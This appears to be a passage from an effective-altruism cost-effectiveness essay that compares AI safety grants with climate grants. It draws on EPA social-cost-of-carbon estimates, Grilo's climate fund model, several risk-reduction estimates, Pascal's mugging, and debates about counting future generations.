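### Where the $190 comes from

The figure is from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). The EPA projected population, income and emissions to 2300, and used a climate model to calculate how much one more tonne of emissions would warm the planet. It then averaged estimates of the resulting damage from three models and discounted future damage to its value in the year of the emissions.

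The discount rate matters a great deal because most of the damage comes late. At a constant 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $14 today, compared with $23 at 1.5% and $8 at 2.5%. EPA uses rates that start at these three levels and change over time. It estimates the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at $190 with the rate that starts at 2%, $340 with the one that starts at 1.5%, and $120 with the one that starts at 2.5%. The central estimate rises to $230 for a tonne emitted in 2030. These estimates are in 2020 dollars and would be roughly a quarter higher in today's dollars.

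EPA warns that its figures are probably too low. They leave out most damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, and the chance that warming crosses a tipping point, after which a natural system changes abruptly.

Later studies try to fill some of the gaps. Jacobo's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026) reports that ocean damage adds $46.20 a tonne, bringing the total to $97.20 from a starting figure lower than EPA's. UC Davis' *The High Cost of Carbon* reports an estimate of just over $280 a tonne for 2020 emissions. A study in *Nature*, summarised by Nature Asia (2026), implies a much higher figure. It found that one long-haul flight a year over the past decade will cause about $25,000 of damage by 2100. If each flight emitted two tonnes per passenger, that is $1,250 a tonne, and the break-even cut in risk rises to about 8 in a billion.

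The US government no longer uses the $190 figure. President Trump's executive order on energy disbanded the group that set a common value for federal agencies. In May 2025, Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a White House memo, told agencies not to put a dollar value on emissions even when the law requires them to count the tonnes. In February 2026, EPA published its repeal of the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

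The memo argues that the uncertainties are too great, listing discount rates, future growth and even whether human emissions are changing the climate, but it doesn't offer a better estimate. Leaving the damage out of a calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is harder to defend than any of the published figures. In 2008 a US appeals court ruled that the value of cutting emissions "is certainly not zero". The memo also tells agencies, where the law allows, to consider only effects within the United States, but a cause-neutral donor counts harm everywhere.

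In the break-even example, EPA includes damage to people who will be born over the next three centuries, while the safety estimate includes only people alive now. This makes the threshold for safety higher than it would be if both sides included the same people.

### Vasco Grilo's model of a climate fund

Grilo compared the causes by how much existential risk each prevents, instead of using dollar values. His model estimates this for the Founders Pledge Climate Fund, so its results don't apply directly to AI for climate.

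He put the existential risk from climate change at 0.01%, the geometric mean of three guesses: 0.1% by Toby Ord, at most 0.01% by 80,000 Hours and 0.001% by the researcher John Halstead. Under current policies, people will emit about 3.8 trillion tonnes of greenhouse gases between 2020 and 2100. Dividing the risk by these emissions gives about 0.27 basis points per trillion tonnes.

Grilo used the fund manager's 95% range for the cost of cutting emissions, from $0.0001 to $10 a tonne. In ten million simulations, a dollar prevented 2,340 tonnes on average, so the fund prevented 0.64 basis points of risk per $1 billion. He compared this with a funding bar of 2.17, the median of several funders' and researchers' judgements from around 2021. The fund's average is less than a third of that bar, which led to the conclusion that Founders Pledge accepted.

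The mean depends almost entirely on the cheapest cases. The median result was only 0.006 basis points, about a hundredth of the mean, and the fund fell short of the bar in more than 95% of the simulations. Grilo himself thought the mean was too high, because it was 70 times an estimate that Founders Pledge had called optimistic for one of its charities.

The gap comes from the shape of the cost distribution, which is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. For such a distribution, the mean number of tonnes per dollar exceeds the median by a factor of

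$$e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A 95% range that spans a factor of 100,000 makes σ about 2.9 and the factor about 75. If the fund's manager had put the cheapest plausible cost at a tenth of a cent instead of a hundredth, the mean would have fallen about fifteenfold. Nobody has data that could tell those two guesses apart.

The funding bar is no more reliable, because it reflects what people said they would pay for rather than what their grants had achieved, and their answers ranged widely. Grilo's mean for the climate fund is well above Open Philanthropy's figure of 0.05 basis points per $1 billion, but Open Philanthropy meant that figure to be conservative.

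### Estimates for safety grants

Rethink Priorities (2023) modelled 12 scenarios for a $100 million project to reduce existential risk. Each scenario specifies the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of the benefit or harm. In the most cautious scenario, the project has a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it does, a 45% chance of making things worse. The expected reduction in existential risk is then about 0.2 basis points per $1 billion. Across the nine scenarios that Rethink Priorities doesn't rule out as implausible, the expected reduction ranges from 0.2 to 7.2 basis points per $1 billion.

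All nine beat the 0.012 threshold, and six beat 1.2. But the sizes of the successes came from what people in effective altruism already considered plausible, and the report assumes that every project does more good than harm on average. Its results therefore show what those beliefs imply but don't test them.

The organisation's cross-cause model lets users enter a range for each input, based on their own beliefs. The software then draws 150,000 random combinations and calculates the result of each. It also picks at random whether the project works, fails or backfires. According to a commenter on one later estimate, the default settings for a small AI alignment project give it a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if it has one, a 30% chance that the effect is bad.

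When the model counts the distant future, 150,000 draws are too few to give a stable average for existential risk projects. Rethink Priorities found that the average kept switching between positive and negative from one run to the next, and settled only after billions of draws. The model also treats its inputs as independent. If projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would have spread fastest through space, their expected value could be hugely negative.

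Other estimates start from the whole field. Sempere assumed that AI safety workers have together lowered existential risk by 0.01–2%, and compared this with a guess at what their work has cost. His estimates range from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction, with a median of $26.7 million. He published the work in July 2026 but wrote it a few years earlier, when the field was much smaller.

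Such a calculation gives the average value, not the marginal one. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* points out that the chance that 500 people avert a disaster is probably much more than half the chance that 1,000 people do.

Lifland used an old guess by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending lasts 30 years and that the risk is 10%, so $3 billion would lower the risk by 10 basis points, or 3.3 per $1 billion. If the guess dates from when the field had about $40 million a year, the extra $100 million amounted to 1.8 doublings of the field's funding. Today it would be less than a tenth of a doubling, so if returns are logarithmic, $1 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.14 basis points.

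*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) assumes that each doubling of research effort lowers the risk by 5% of its current level. With a 1% risk and $3.5 billion of past spending, this gives a reduction of 2.1 basis points per $1 billion. The only support for the 5% figure is a forum comment that suggested 5–10%. Hazem also learned after publication that the forecasters credited with the post's main risk figure, 0.75%, had said 25%.

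| Estimate | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Break-even with climate grants at $10 a tonne | 0.012 |
| Lifland, adjusted for today's funding | 0.14 |
| Rethink Priorities, nine scenarios | 0.2–7.2 |
| Break-even with climate grants at $0.10 a tonne | 1.2 |
| Hazem's 5% per doubling, with a 1% risk | 2.1 |
| Lifland, unadjusted | 3.3 |
| Sempere, median cost (range) | 37 (0.8–560) |

Every estimate in the table beats the first threshold, but together they shouldn't give the donor much more confidence than any one of them would. They come from people who read each other's work, and each depends on a guess about what safety research achieves. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, another attempt from 2026, shows how widely such guesses can vary. Its cautious estimate is 830 years of life saved per researcher, and its median estimate is 5 million.

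### Acting on tiny probabilities

Some people refuse to act on a chance as small as one in a billion. If a donor would always give money for a tiny chance of a large enough benefit, anyone could get that money by making up a large enough benefit. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

The chance is tiny here mainly because the grant is small. AI researchers' median estimate of the whole risk was 5%, and doubling past AI safety spending would take 3,500 grants of $1 million. If those grants together would achieve something worthwhile, each should be credited with a share of it. The same applies to climate grants, since saving 100,000 tonnes avoids only 0.00025% of a year's carbon dioxide emissions, too little to have a measurable effect on temperature.

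But climate scientists know roughly how much a trillion tonnes warms the planet, so they can scale that figure down to 100,000 tonnes. Nobody knows how much $1 billion of safety research changes the risk. An estimate of 1.2 in a billion is therefore much less reliable than a similarly small estimate for the climate, and the research could even increase the risk. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Hazem's post, wrote that the hard part is making sure your impact is positive.

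Uncertainty about whether a study will help or harm can greatly shrink its estimated benefit. Suppose a study either lowers the risk by ten in a billion or raises it by the same amount. If it has a 56% chance of helping, the expected reduction is 1.2 in a billion, just enough to match the climate grant, but at 50% the expected reduction is zero. Telling those two cases apart would take good judgement, so a donor would do better to choose a study whose ways of backfiring are easier to rule out.

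A funder can also reject weak grants without rejecting small probabilities altogether, by setting a minimum risk reduction per dollar. Sempere imagines a project that employs 10–100 million people for decades and eliminates an otherwise certain catastrophe. It would cost about $3 billion per basis point of risk removed, so each $1 billion would remove about 0.3 basis points. He would refuse to fund anything less cost-effective. A safety grant that only just matched the $10 climate grant would fall far short of this minimum, because eliminating an otherwise certain catastrophe at that rate would cost over $800 trillion, about eight years of the world's output.

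A donor's attitude to risk matters too. Rethink Priorities found that even a slight aversion to wasting money or doing harm made projects with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing, though those with a 10% chance could still be worthwhile. It also found that work on existential risk became more attractive relative to other causes for someone who most wants to avoid terrible outcomes for the world.

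### Marking down estimates that nobody can test

A donor who compares many speculative grants and picks the one with the highest estimated benefit will tend to choose one whose benefit is overestimated. Checking results usually exposes such mistakes, but nobody can check whether a safety grant prevented human extinction.

The standard remedy is to combine the estimate with what the donor believed beforehand, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose the donor starts out thinking that a safety grant and a climate grant are about equally good, give or take a factor of ten. A calculation then finds that the safety grant is 100 times better, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale the calculation's error is twice as large as the donor's own uncertainty, so it gets a weight of

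$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^2} = \frac{1}{5}$$

and the donor should conclude that safety is about 100^(1/5), or 2.5, times better. If the calculation were reliable to within a factor of ten, its weight would be a half and the answer would be ten times better.

Marking down the safety estimate can therefore remove most of a very large advantage, but it doesn't reverse that advantage unless the donor already had a reason to favour climate. It is also unfair to mark down only the safety estimate, because the $0.10 a tonne for climate policy also comes from guesses about what would have happened without a campaign. The solar forecast deserves a smaller markdown because its accuracy is easy to measure, although its effect on emissions is less certain.

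Safety work can get some feedback as well. Sempere suggests comparing people who barely got into a fellowship with people who barely missed out, much as Howell did with energy grants. That could show whether the programme produces more safety researchers, but the donor would still have to guess how much each one lowers the risk.

### Counting future generations

To include future people, let F be the number of lives at stake, present and future, divided by the 8 billion people alive now. Climate change poses some existential risk too, so a climate grant also becomes more valuable as F grows. The break-even cut in extinction risk is then

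$$\Delta = T\left(\frac{S}{LF} + q\right)$$

where T is the number of tonnes saved, S the social cost of carbon, L the $16 quadrillion value of everyone alive now, and q the existential risk prevented per tonne. Grilo's figures make q about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

| Lives at stake | F | Break-even cut in risk from $1 million, at $10 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 1 | 1.2 in a billion |
| 90 billion, Hazem's estimate | 11 | 0.11 in a billion |
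| 10 billion people at a time for 10 billion years, each living for 100 | 125 million | 0.0027 in a billion |

Counting future generations therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of up to about 400. It can't lower the threshold further, because almost all of the climate grant's value then comes from its own effect on existential risk.

In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such calculations exaggerate the value of preventing extinction. One of his objections is that surviving this century doesn't help future people much if humanity dies out in the next.

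His simplest model gives each century that humanity survives a value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} v(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk, the expected value rises by fv, to v(1 − r + fr)/r. So removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, however long the future might have been.

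In this model, removing a given share of the risk is worth no more when the risk is higher, because the future that a project saves is then likely to be shorter. For a fixed cut in risk, F is roughly 1/r, or about five if the risk is 20% a century and 100 if it is 1%.

People who expect a long future generally reply that this century is unusually dangerous. If humanity survives the invention of advanced AI, it may become wise enough, or spread far enough, for the risk to stay very low afterwards. F could then be enormous. But this argument requires a confident forecast about technology and politics many centuries from now, and Rethink Priorities lists doubts about such forecasts as a reason to count only the next few generations.

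Thorstad also objects that many large estimates of F depend on humanity filling the Earth or settling other planets, while birth rates might fall and leave far fewer people. Supporters can reply that F would still be large if the population stayed at its current level for a few thousand years.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) use standard population models to raise another challenge to prioritizing extinction prevention. In a simple case, each generation's size is proportional to the size of the one before, so saving 23 average people now makes every future generation 2.8 billionths larger. Lowering extinction risk by 2.8 in a billion adds the same expected number of people, so F cancels and the threshold doesn't change. The result doesn't hold if land or food limits the population, or if most of the people saved are too old to have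 children.

In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) raises the separate possibility that preventing extinction would mostly lead to futures only slightly better than the ones it replaces, rather than to the very best ones. A civilisation that barely survives its first dangerous AI could still collapse soon afterwards.

These objections limit the case for safety based on future people, but they hardly affect the original break-even point of 1.2 in a billion, because that calculation counts only people who are already alive.

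### Climate change and other catastrophes

Climate change could cause a catastrophe indirectly even if it never threatened extinction by itself. Crop failures and migration might make a nuclear war more likely, or leave governments too busy to deal with a pandemic or a dangerous AI system. A commenter on Grilo's model suggested that an abrupt climate disaster could also lead to AI with worse values.

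This is a good reason to include q in the calculation, but q is small. If we use Grilo's figures and count only people alive now, the existential risk from a tonne of emissions costs about 44 cents, compared with $190 for the harm in EPA's estimate. Ord's higher guess would raise the 44 cents to about $4.40. The guesses by 80,000 Hours and Halstead already allow for indirect effects, so adding a separate amount for war would count some of the risk twice.

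If future people dominate the calculation, the 44 cents matters more than the $190. At $10 a tonne, a climate grant would match the lowest of Rethink Priorities' estimates for reducing existential risk (0.2 basis points per $1 billion) only if the existential risk from climate change were about 73%. At $0.10 a tonne, that risk would have to be about 0.7%, seven times Ord's guess.

The second figure isn't absurd, given how little research there is on the worst cases. The risk from one more tonne may also rise as the planet warms. If the total risk grows with the square of the temperature increase, a tonne emitted at 4°C of warming adds twice as much risk as one emitted at 2°C. Grilo's average already accounts for some of this increase.

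Halstead objects that a donor who fears war between great powers should work directly on relations between them. A climate grant affects the chance of war through a long chain of emissions, warming, harvests, politics and a decision to fight. A grant for diplomacy skips most of those steps, though its effect on the chance of war is also hard to measure.
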